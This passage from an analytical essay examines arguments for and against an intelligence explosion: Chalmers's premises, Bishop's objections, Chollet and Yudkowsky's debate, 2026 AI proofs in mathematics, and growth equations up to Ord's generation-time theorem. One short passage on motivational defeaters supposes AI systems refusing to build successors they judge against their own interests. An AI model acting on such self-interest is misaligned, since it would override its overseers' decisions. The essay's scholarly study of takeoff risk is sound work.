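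This version still needs a numerical scale, since "10 percent more" means nothing without one. Ord points out that chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the usual Elo rating, but exponentially if one measures their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A change of scale can even create an explosion. Hutter imagines a chess program whose intelligence *I* rises towards 1, the value for perfect play. If one measures 1/(1 − *I*) instead, a program at 0.9 scores 10, one at 0.99 scores 100, and perfect play scores infinity, though the program plays the same chess on either scale. Chalmers accepts that if his argument works on one scale, it almost certainly fails on another. He asks only for a scale that fits our intuitive idea of being far more intelligent.

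The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any scale people devised would be too human-centred. Chalmers replied that such a scale would at least measure something people care about, so an explosion on it would still be important.

### Turing and the average person

Chalmers has little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He expects a 10 percent gain in intelligence to bring breakthroughs that raise the next generation's intelligence by well over 10 percent. As his one example, he suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance.

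Thorstad objects that this samples a single early moment in the history of computing, when the easiest discoveries had not yet been made. A sceptic can accept that progress was fast then but deny that it will stay fast. Thorstad also has broader reasons to expect it to slow.

He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers could instead use the version of his argument that relies on design ability alone. But then the example works only if Turing's computer was good at designing, and it is not obvious that it could design anything. It is also not obvious that the gap between Turing and an average person was small, and what Turing designed is a good reason to think it was very large.

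The computer scientist Toby Walsh similarly objects that being intelligent at a task is different from being able to improve one's intelligence at it. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) cites Chalmers's step-by-step proof in response, but notes that the proof assumes the proportionality thesis, which is the claim in dispute. Awret reports that in the symposium the AI researcher Igor Aleksander suggested that extra intelligence may bring less and less extra design ability. Aleksander also thought that designing a machine more intelligent than a person would require complete self-knowledge. Chalmers answered only the second point in detail, arguing that machine learning and artificial evolution could produce such a machine without designers who fully understand their own minds.

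Thorstad's objections succeed against the Turing example. They leave the thesis with little support but do not refute it. Rapid progress could also matter without reaching AI++. Even with the shrinking gain in the table, the tenth machine scores 54 percent above people. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a recent assessment of philosophers' criticisms, calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that AI improving AI could soon change these systems' capabilities enough to affect safety.

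### Obstacles and defeaters

Chalmers divides the things that could prevent an explosion into structural obstacles, correlation obstacles and defeaters. A structural obstacle would mean that no interesting ability amplifies itself. People might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, they might be unable to design anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns might diminish. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the upper limit. He takes diminishing returns more seriously, but thinks that intelligent designers could leap to a promising design far from existing ones instead of improving the last one a little.

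Even if intelligence stopped rising, greater speed might have some of the same effects. In 2012 Chalmers imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. He thought such a being would be many levels beyond us.

Defeaters apply when people or machines have the ability to continue but do not use it. *Situational* defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a disaster or a shortage of energy or money. Chalmers admits that the line is blurry, since one could also say that people who lack the resources never had the ability. His conclusion is weaker than it looks, because if a permanent shortage of computer chips counts as a defeater, the conclusion could be true even if no explosion ever happens.

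*Motivational* defeaters arise when people or machines do not want to continue, or when somebody stops them. The public might turn against AI, or governments might ban it. AI+ systems might decline to build successors because people designed them that way, or because they realised that successors would not be in their interests. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, though he finds it far from obvious that there will be any. Hutter agrees that disinclination is the most likely obstacle to a singularity, but does not think it very likely.

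The reluctance would have to be widespread to prevent an explosion. A single AI+ that greatly valued creating better AI+ could set one off by itself if it came first, although earlier AI+ systems might be able to stop a later one. Cadets and staff at the West Point military academy told Chalmers that the American government would probably not try to prevent AI+, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

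## Whether computers can match the human mind

Chalmers's first premise, that people will build human-level AI, is false if human minds can do something that no computer can. J. Mark Bishop, a professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths, University of London, thinks human minds can. He wrote *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* (Bishop, 2015) in reply to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who told a television interviewer in December 2014 that AI "would take off on its own", redesign itself ever faster and supersede humanity.

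Bishop takes the singularity to depend on *strong AI*, the view that a machine running the right program would really think, understand and be conscious. *Weak AI* aims only to simulate intelligent behaviour. But Good's argument needs only weak AI, because a machine that simulated a brilliant engineer would still produce working designs. Chalmers defined AI by behaviour alone for much the same reason. So an argument that computers lack some part of the human mind threatens the intelligence explosion only if it shows a limit on what computers can do, not just on what they experience or understand.

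### Dancing with Pixies

Bishop calls his argument about consciousness "Dancing with Pixies". He assumes that a robot has conscious experiences because of the program its computer runs, and derives a conclusion he considers absurd:

1. Take one run of the program on one fixed input. The run is then just a list of states, say A, B, A, C.
2. Over the same period a rock also passes through a series of physical states. Call them 1, 2, 3 and 4.
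3. Let 1 and 3 stand for A, 2 for B, and 4 for C. On this mapping, a technique Bishop takes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, the rock goes through the same run as the computer.
4. If going through the run is enough to produce the robot's experience, the rock has that experience too. Other mappings give it countless other experiences, and the same goes for a cup of tea.
5. So consciousness is everywhere, a view known as *panpsychism*. Anyone who rejects panpsychism must also reject the idea that running a program produces consciousness.

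The standard reply, made by Chalmers among others, is that the rock doesn't run the program, because running a program also involves what would have happened with a different input. The computer would have gone through different states, while the rock's states would have been the same. Bishop can answer that he considers only a single run, and it is hard to see how states the computer never entered could affect what it experienced. Philosophers still disagree, and some are willing to accept panpsychism.

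Good's argument does not depend on whether Bishop is right. If he is, the robot has no experiences but is just as capable. Nobody could use the rock to do the robot's work, because writing the mapping requires already knowing the computer's run.

### The Chinese room

In 2012 a Google neural network learned to pick out cats after processing 10 million images from YouTube videos, without anyone labelling the cats. Bishop argues that such a network does not understand what it sees, using a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagines sitting in a room and following a program's instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and the answers he passes back are as good as a native speaker's, though he understands no Chinese. A computer running the program does only what Searle does, so it understands no Chinese either. Searle concludes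 that manipulating symbols is not enough to give them meaning.

Critics usually answer that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle replied that if he memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. His critics think that a mind running on Searle's brain could understand things that Searle does not.

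Another reply is to put the computer in a robot, so that its symbols are connected to real things. Bishop doubts that this would help. He and Slawomir Nasuto considered robots controlled by living neurons in a dish, and animals whose movements an experimenter controls, for example by stimulating their neurons with light. Both connect a nervous system to a moving body, but the experimenter imposes the connection, and it has nothing to do with what the cells or the animal need. Bishop and Nasuto concluded that understanding requires the right kind of connection, running in the right direction, and that attaching an AI to a "tin can robot" will not provide it.

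Searle may well be right about understanding, but his argument assumes that the Chinese room performs perfectly. Its answers to questions about computer design would therefore be as good as its answers about anything else. A series of Chinese rooms could then design better and better Chinese rooms, even if no one in them understood the questions or the answers.

Bishop mentions one failure of performance. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that a change too small for a person to notice could make an image network misclassify a picture, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different data. This weakness is real, but it does not follow from Searle's argument, which would apply equally to a network that never made a mistake.

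### Gödel's theorem

Bishop's remaining argument comes from the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose. It is more relevant to the singularity because, if it works, people can establish mathematical truths that no computer can.

Penrose starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules so exact that a computer can check every step. For any consistent formal system that can handle basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct an arithmetical statement that amounts to "this system cannot prove this statement". If the system proved it, the system would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove the statement, so the statement is true.

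The philosopher John Lucas, and later Penrose, used this against AI:

1. Suppose a program captured everything a mathematician can prove. It would be equivalent to some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its own Gödel statement.
3. The mathematician can see that this statement is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something F cannot, and no program captures what mathematicians do.

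Most critics reject step 3. The mathematician can see only that the statement is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that too. To remove the "if", the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, but a program that could match a mathematician may be far too complicated for anyone to tell. Mathematicians also make mistakes, so the system that describes them may be inconsistent.

Penrose later offered a subtler version of the argument. Chalmers replied that it assumes mathematicians know their own reasoning is sound, and argued that this assumption leads to a contradiction whether or not they are machines. A similar trick works on people. Penrose cannot consistently assert "Penrose cannot consistently assert this sentence", though everyone else can see that it is true, and people don't consider this a weakness in his mathematics.

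The argument therefore probably fails. Even if it succeeded, it would rule out an intelligence explosion only if designing better machines required the special insight Penrose has in mind, and nobody has shown that it does.

### The mathematics of 2026

Bishop concludes more broadly from Penrose's work that computers lack mathematical and creative insight. He also warns against what the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the *first-step fallacy*, the mistake of treating early progress as a step towards a distant goal. A monkey that climbs a tree gets a little nearer the Moon but cannot reach it that way.

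AI has progressed very far in mathematics. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) recalls that Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, enough for silver, and 35 in 2025, enough for gold. In 2020 Szegedy argued that computers should overtake people at proving theorems by 2030, since they had done so at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s. His audience took this for a joke because he had only two data points, but his prediction now looks too cautious.

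In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. One mathematician wrote in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that they would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In October it released hundreds of results at once, most of them from a single prompt, according to a report summarised by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

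Dreyfus was right that early progress in AI doesn't guarantee that computers will match the human mind. But anyone who uses his point as an objection has to say where progress will stop. Bishop guessed that it would stop before computers achieved mathematical insight.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a simple version in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). If each whole number *x* had a 1/ln *x* chance of being prime, one would expect about 78,630 primes up to a million. The true number is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error in this estimate never grows much faster than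 the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 when the limit is a million.

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, after several independently written programs had checked the proof, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

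The proof does not refute Penrose. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein checked it himself and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof therefore lies inside one fixed formal system, and Penrose never denied that a computer can prove whatever is provable in such a system. A very simple program could in principle have found the proof by trying every possible proof in turn, though far too slowly to be useful. Testing Penrose's claim directly would require a statement that mathematicians can see is true but that no machine can establish.

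Gödel's statements are true but unprovable within their own systems. The Riemann hypothesis turned out not to be such a statement for the usual axioms, but this does not affect Penrose's argument.

Gödel's work also limits what the checks can guarantee. Two of the checking programs come with a proof that they can never accept a false proof, but that proof assumes set theory, which cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so at some point people have to trust it. A defender of Penrose could say that this trust is the insight machines lack. But people also trust set theory because it has worked for a century without producing a known contradiction, and a machine can learn from a track record too.

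Bishop's broader claim about insight holds up less well. In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they probably require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). In the announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes combining two ideas from a simpler setting and steering Claude to the right analogy. He writes that Claude then made dozens of suggestions that left him "in awe", and that it "far outpaced me near the finish line".

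Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and outsiders can't yet easily judge the ideas because hardly anyone can read the proof. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, it would fill about 60,000 pages in ordinary language; Alpöge's original figure of 250,000 was a joke. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) observes that a proof could once exist only if its author understood it, and that this is no longer true. The situation is rather like Searle's room, in that the answer is right but possibly nobody understands all of it.

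A smaller result from August is clearer evidence of insight. Anthropic staff asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it made progress on a related problem about the Riemann zeta function. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that Claude seemed to have supplied one.

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman defends a narrower version of Bishop's claim in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026), written before Alpöge's announcement. He accepts that AI can prove hard theorems but doubts that it can invent new concepts, which he thinks matter more. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then transformed algebra by explaining why, using the symmetries of the solutions. Mathematicians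 now use Galois's ideas everywhere but have largely forgotten Abel's original proof.

The results of 2026 don't settle whether a machine could do what Galois did. *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (2026) notes that Alan Turing divided mathematical reasoning into intuition and ingenuity. It suggests that machines can learn part of intuition, but leaves open whether they can learn all of it. An intelligence explosion may not require a machine to match Galois, however. If engineers can keep improving AI by refining existing methods, a machine that is merely very good at solving problems could do the same.

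### A person working with an AI

Bishop predicts that a person working with an AI will always be more powerful than the same AI alone, so "the singularity will never be televised". The Riemann proof gives this prediction some support. Alpöge guided Claude for months. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI hype, concludes that current AI could not have produced the proof alone.

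In other cases the person contributed much less. For the August result, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that staff asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and, after a first run failed, told it to "believe in yourself". Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself (subagents). Most of October's results needed only one prompt. This doesn't strictly refute Bishop, because nobody tested the same AI on the same problems with and without an expert partner. But the word "always" looks hard to defend when the partner sometimes contributes little more than encouragement.

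Even if he is right, an intelligence explosion could happen. Suppose a person always adds something to what an AI can do alone. A person and an AI could design a better AI, and the person could then work with that one to design an even better one. Waiting for the person might slow this process, but it would not stop it. Vinge included close partnerships between people and computers among his routes to the singularity.

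### Artificial stupidity

Bishop thinks AI's stupidity threatens humanity's existence. He served on the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and his main worry is weapons that fire without a human deciding when. The laws of war require soldiers to tell combatants from civilians, judge whether force is necessary, and keep it proportionate. He doubts that machines can do any of this reliably. In an example he takes from Human Rights Watch, a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A person would probably understand the scene, but a machine might detect two armed people and someone charging towards it.

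Bishop also fears that automated systems will provoke one another. In 2011 two pricing programs on Amazon pushed an out-of-print book about flies to $23,698,655.93. This can happen if one program matches its rival's price and the other charges 25 percent more than its rival, because each round then raises both prices by 25 percent. At that rate, a $40 book passes $23 million after about sixty rounds. Bishop imagines a similar escalation between two robot armies on the Korean border, where South Korea installed robots with machine guns in 2010. People operated those robots remotely, but he worries that more independent ones could turn a minor incursion into a nuclear war.

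The book's price also counts against Bishop's claim that robots have no goals of their own and so would not set out to subjugate humanity unless an engineer explicitly programmed them to. Nobody programmed the pricing software to charge $23 million for a book about flies. A machine can do serious harm that its makers never intended, whether or not it has goals of its own.

Bishop is fond of AI as a useful tool with people in charge. He likes robots that clean floors and mow lawns, and rough translation that helps people talk across languages. He also worked on a system for analysing public spending, which the UK National Audit Office used to identify possible savings of more than £500 million a year in National Health Service purchasing. He writes that such projects tempt him to fall "headstrong-in-love with AI again".

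### Chollet on intelligence and its setting

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning software Keras, disputes the intelligence explosion itself in his November 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argues that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, tools and a civilisation as well as a brain. A clever person who grew up in the jungle, he writes, would be "but a hairless ape". He compares improving only the brain to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole production line to keep up. If he is right, this limits what machines can do, whether or not they have experiences.

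Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Chollet had claimed that general intelligence does not exist, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that this average includes worlds without patterns, unlike ours.

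Suppose a coin has landed heads 150 times and tails 75 times. Laplace's rule, which adds one to each count, puts the chance of heads next time at 151/227, or about two-thirds. The rule works for a coin with any bias, and if the coin is fair, it predicts almost as well as assuming even odds from the start. A person is more general than the rule, because they would also notice a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. A machine could be more general than a person in the same way, and the theorem doesn't rule this out.

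Chollet also pointed out that people with extremely high IQs do not take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that all human brains have nearly the same design, so the differences between people reveal little about what a very different mind could do. People reached the Moon even though not even the cleverest chimpanzees have ever built a rocket. Yudkowsky's answer seems right, and it defeats Chollet's inference from high-IQ people to AI.

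The harder question is how much a machine depends on its surroundings. Yudkowsky's favourite example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed centuries of human Go knowledge after playing against itself for three days. But the rules of Go supply everything a program needs for practice. Lean provides similar feedback in mathematics by automatically checking each step of a proof. Marcus stresses that the Riemann proof relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines that took many people years to write. He adds that most other fields have nothing like them. Chollet could fairly cite this as support for his view.

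In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky says the methods behind the proof should carry over to anything one can definitely test, including "make AI better at making AI". Engineers can test whether a new model is better than the old one, but training a model costs far more than checking a line of Lean. Williams thinks the proof may be an early sign of faster progress in AI, but also that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

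Chollet's point about civilisation exposes the same gap as Good's comparison of a machine with a single person. Since no individual can build an AI better than themselves, he sees no reason why an individual AI could. Yudkowsky replied that human brains combine badly. The chess champion Garry Kasparov, for example, once beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with help from four chess masters. One game is weak evidence, and engineering is easier to divide into separate jobs than chess. But an AI doesn't have to work alone either, as Claude's 60 subagents showed.

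In the AI Podcast Clips interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet agreed that recursive self-improvement is "absolutely a real thing". He thinks it usually fails to explode because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. Yudkowsky accepts that bottlenecks would slow progress somewhat. He guesses that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster might speed up progress only fiftyfold, which would still be an enormous change. Chollet makes a good case that a machine cannot improve in isolation, but his essay gives no figures for how much the machine's surroundings would slow it down.

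## The mathematics of an intelligence explosion

Chollet and Yudkowsky agree that AI can help improve AI and that bottlenecks will slow the process. They disagree about whether each improvement shortens or lengthens the time to the next. A simple growth equation reduces that disagreement to the size of one number.

Let A be some measure of how capable an AI system is, and suppose the system works on improving itself. Economists usually describe such a feedback loop like this:

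dA/dt = kA^r

The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and r measures how much a higher A speeds up further progress. When A doubles, the speed rises by 41 percent if r is ½, doubles if r is 1, and quadruples if r is 2.

Starting from A = 1, the solution for r = 1 is A = e^(kt). For any other r it is

A = [1 + (1 − r)kt]^(1/(1 − r))

Suppose k is 0.1 and t is in years, so that A starts out growing at 10 percent a year for every value of r. With r = ½, the solution is (1 + t/20)², which reaches 4 after 20 years and 9 after 40. A never stops growing, but its percentage growth keeps falling. With r = 1, growth stays at 10 percent a year, and A is 7.4 after 20 years and 55 after 40. With r = 2, the solution is 1/(1 − t/10). A is 2 after five years, 10 after nine years and 100 after 9.9 years, and it becomes infinite at ten years.

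The doubling times show where the infinity comes from.

| | r = ½ | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 8.3 years | 6.9 years | 5 years |
| Second doubling | 11.7 years | 6.9 years | 2.5 years |
| Third doubling | 16.6 years | 6.9 years | 1.25 years |
| Fourth doubling | 23.4 years | 6.9 years | 0.6 years |
| All doublings together | infinite | infinite | 10 years |

Each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, this factor is below 1, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

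The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised to find that r = 2 was enough for a singularity. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, then showed that any r above 1 is enough, although the date may be very far off. With r = 1.01 and the same 10 percent start, A becomes infinite after 1,000 years. After the first 100 years, A is about 37,600, compared with about 22,000 under ordinary exponential growth, which never becomes infinite. With realistic measurement errors, the two curves would be hard to tell apart.

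### What r depends on

Recent work on AI research gets r from a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the version Ord uses, technology A improves at the speed

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers working at the same time make only 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as much progress. The exponent β, which is above 0, measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, then each time A doubles, the same team's yearly percentage progress falls by 24 percent.

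With a fixed number of human researchers, r is 1 − β, so progress is slower than exponential. Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to a growing population, which supplies more and more researchers.

AI could supply them much faster. Let A now be the efficiency of AI software and C the computing power available to run it. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

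dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays fixed, this is the original growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β, so r exceeds 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. That happens when the extra AI researchers that come with each improvement more than make up for the increasing difficulty of finding the next one.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, then r is 1.2. A doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the rate of progress by 1.52, but ideas also become harder to find, which multiplies it by 0.76. Together, these effects make progress 15 percent faster. If the first doubling takes a year, all the others follow within another 6.7 years. If β is 0.9 instead, r is 0.7 and each doubling takes 23 percent longer than the last.

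This derivation assumes that AI does all the research and that research consists only of thinking. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, add the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Better software does not increase the supply of chips, so adding AI researchers helps less. In the formula, λ shrinks to λα, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how much the thinking contributes. With their central values, λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5, an explosion requires β to be below 0.3, so the example with β = 0.4 would no longer explode.

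Davidson and Houlden define their own r as λα/β, which has the same threshold of 1. Their median guess is 1.2, close enough to the threshold that modest errors in the data could put the estimate on the wrong side of it.

Other feedback loops could help software cross the threshold. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and greater wealth funds more research. In the model, growth explodes if these loops together outweigh diminishing returns, even if no single loop does. In the paper's simple simulation, AI takes over all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and a singularity arrives within six years.

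Ord points out that Jones's equation, applied this way, describes growth in efficiency. The result is a very large number of AI researchers, none of them necessarily cleverer than the first, which is not yet the intelligence explosion that Good described. Ord treats this result as something like a lower bound, because the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

### Solomonoff's four years

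The most famous example of an explosion, which Hutter took from Yudkowsky, involves computer speed. AI systems take over making computers faster, so each doubling of speed halves the time until the next. The doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, which adds up to four years. Ord credits the idea to Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI. In the growth equation, this corresponds to r = 2 and k = ¼.

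Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, since either could happen without the other. He also considers a combination of the two, in which both speed and intelligence become infinite after four years if each round makes the machines 10 percent more intelligent and twice as fast.

Chalmers adds that the laws of physics would prevent this, and they would matter soon. Reaching a hundred times the original intelligence takes 49 rounds, and the last would have to finish in about a fifth of a microsecond. Light travels less than 70 metres in that time, and nobody could design and manufacture a processor in it, however quickly they thought.

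In the original model, published in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the computing power a dollar buys initially doubles every four years. In the model, people spend a fixed sum each year on AI computer scientists, who join the human ones. Once there are as many AI scientists as human ones, the doubling time falls to two years, and it keeps falling as more join.

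Solomonoff guessed that hardware to match one human brain cost $10 million in 1985. He expected that forty years later, $100 million would buy the equivalent of the whole computer science community, which he put at 10,000 brains. If people then spent $10 million a year on more hardware, his equations reached infinity after about 11 years. The time fell to about four and a half years at $100 million a year and rose to about 21 years at $1 million, so a hundredfold difference in spending changed it by less than a factor of five.

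He did not believe in the infinity, because an infinity in science, he wrote, usually means that the equations are breaking down. He expected a scientific community at least 100 times as large as today's, which would still be dramatic. He compared the result to a single year that brought relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, fusion bombs, lasers and computers.

The weak point is the assumption about research. In Jones's terms, Solomonoff set λ at 1 and β at 0, which means that researchers never duplicate each other's work and ideas never get harder to find. He admitted that only faith, based on past performance, supported the hope that new technologies would keep making computing cheaper. In an afterthought, he suggested that λ might even be above 1 for machines, because the parts of one large machine could share all their information, while two scientists in different rooms communicate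 slowly, in words. This is a fair point about duplicated effort, but it doesn't affect β.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, and that computers produce new knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed. These assumptions give a singularity, but he called the first "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. He then tried weaker versions of it. If the world's computing power is proportional to its knowledge, growth is only exponential. If computing power is proportional to the square of knowledge, for example because both the power of each computer and the number of computers rise with knowledge, there is again a singularity.

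The programmer Hal Finney objected that even the weaker versions ignored diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating ever more computers and people. In the same mailing-list exchange, *Re: Hans Moravec*, another participant complained that such exercises amounted to reinventing fifty years of economic research on growth. Models based on Jones's equation partly address both complaints, since λ and β represent the two problems Finney named.

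### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. In August 2026, Ord showed that this isn't true of faster-than-exponential growth in general. He replaced kA^r with an arbitrary function f(A), so that a small rise dA takes time dA/f(A). The time needed to reach infinity is the sum of these times, which is the integral of 1/f(A). There is a singularity if this integral is finite.

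For f(A) = A log A, the integral is infinite, even though A log A grows faster than A. The logarithm of A grows exponentially, so the number of digits in A roughly doubles at regular intervals. If it doubles once a year, A might go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. After ten years A has more than a thousand digits, but it remains finite then and at every later date.

Moravec had come across this kind of growth in 2003. Kurzweil thought it more plausible than infinite growth because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

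Growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach a singularity could come about if A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of their total number because they learn a little from one another. But the range is narrow, since there is a singularity again if f(A) is A(log A)^1.01, and a small amount of duplicated effort would slow growth to exponential or below. Ord says he would have regarded this middle category as an interesting footnote if he had not gone on to consider how long each round of improvement takes.

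### Generation time

All the equations so far treat improvement as continuous. In practice, someone has to design, train and deploy a new model before it can contribute to the next one. Ord compares this to the howl of feedback between a microphone and a speaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time it takes to cross the gap. A listener can ignore steps that short, but a round of AI improvement can last months or years, and steps that long change the result completely.

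Suppose A starts at 1 and each round takes a year and adds A² to A. A is 2 after the first year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, and it passes ten trillion at the end of the sixth year. The continuous equation dA/dt = A², with the same starting value, reaches infinity after exactly one year. With yearly rounds, A is finite on every date, because only a finite number of rounds come before it and each adds a finite amount. This holds for any rule that sets the size of the gains, as long as rounds never get shorter than some fixed minimum.

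Ord calls the time one round takes the *generation time*, a term he borrows from the study of populations and epidemics. His theorem gives the exact conditions for a singularity when A grows in rounds:

A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains in A add up to infinity.

He calls the first condition the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher known for paradoxes about infinitely many steps, and the second the boundlessness condition. Both are necessary for A to grow without bound in a finite time. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains add up to a finite number, A never exceeds a fixed level. The two conditions together are also sufficient, because infinitely many rounds then finish within a finite time, and their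 gains carry A past every finite level.

Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other, and Ord gives two examples to show how strange the consequences are.

In the first, round number *n* takes 1/n years, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 8 and 2,048 in the first three rounds, and the fourth, which ends just after two years, brings it to a number with 620 digits. But there is no singularity, because the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit, so infinitely many rounds cannot fit into a finite time. It takes about 12,400 rounds to fill ten years.

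In the second example, round *n* takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is very slightly less, and adds only 1/n to A. The rounds take about 100.6 years in total, while the gains follow the series above and add up to infinity. So there is a singularity in about a century.

Anyone living through these two histories would rank them the other way round. In the second history, A has gained only about 461 by one year before the singularity, and about 2,200 by one second before it. In the first history, A passed that level in the fourth round. Whether a model contains a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how disruptive the growth would be.

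The theorem also implies that generation time, the length of each round, is a better guide than doubling time to whether there will be a singularity. In the example with yearly rounds, each round contains more doublings than the last, so the doubling time shrinks towards zero. But the generation time stays at one year, and there is no singularity. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading AI companies to report how long their rounds take.

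Rising growth rates are not enough to show that a singularity is coming either. Suppose AI improves by 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second, 30 percent in the third, and so on. After a year it is about 310 times better, and growth is faster than exponential, but if the pattern continues, A stays finite forever. The theorem's conditions concern the whole infinite series of rounds, so no finite stretch of data can establish whether they hold. A measured r above 1 is still some evidence for an explosion, particularly if rounds are also getting much shorter.

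### The likely phases of an explosion

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite in reality. Davidson and Houlden, for example, build a ceiling into their model by lowering their r a little each time software doubles, until r reaches 0. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and from then on progress slows.

Ord thinks the generation time will probably be the first thing to make the growth equations fail. Some rounds of improvement are very short. An AI agent can rewrite the software around it, such as its instructions and tools, in seconds. But this affects only a small part of what makes the agent good at research, and the gains would soon run out unless the underlying model also improved. Better methods for training a model take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. AI may shorten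 all of these times, but probably not to zero.

If each round improves AI by a fixed percentage, Ord expects an explosion to go through these phases:

0. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at human speed.
1. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter. Growth is now faster than exponential.
2. The rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
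3. AI approaches a ceiling, and growth slows and levels off.

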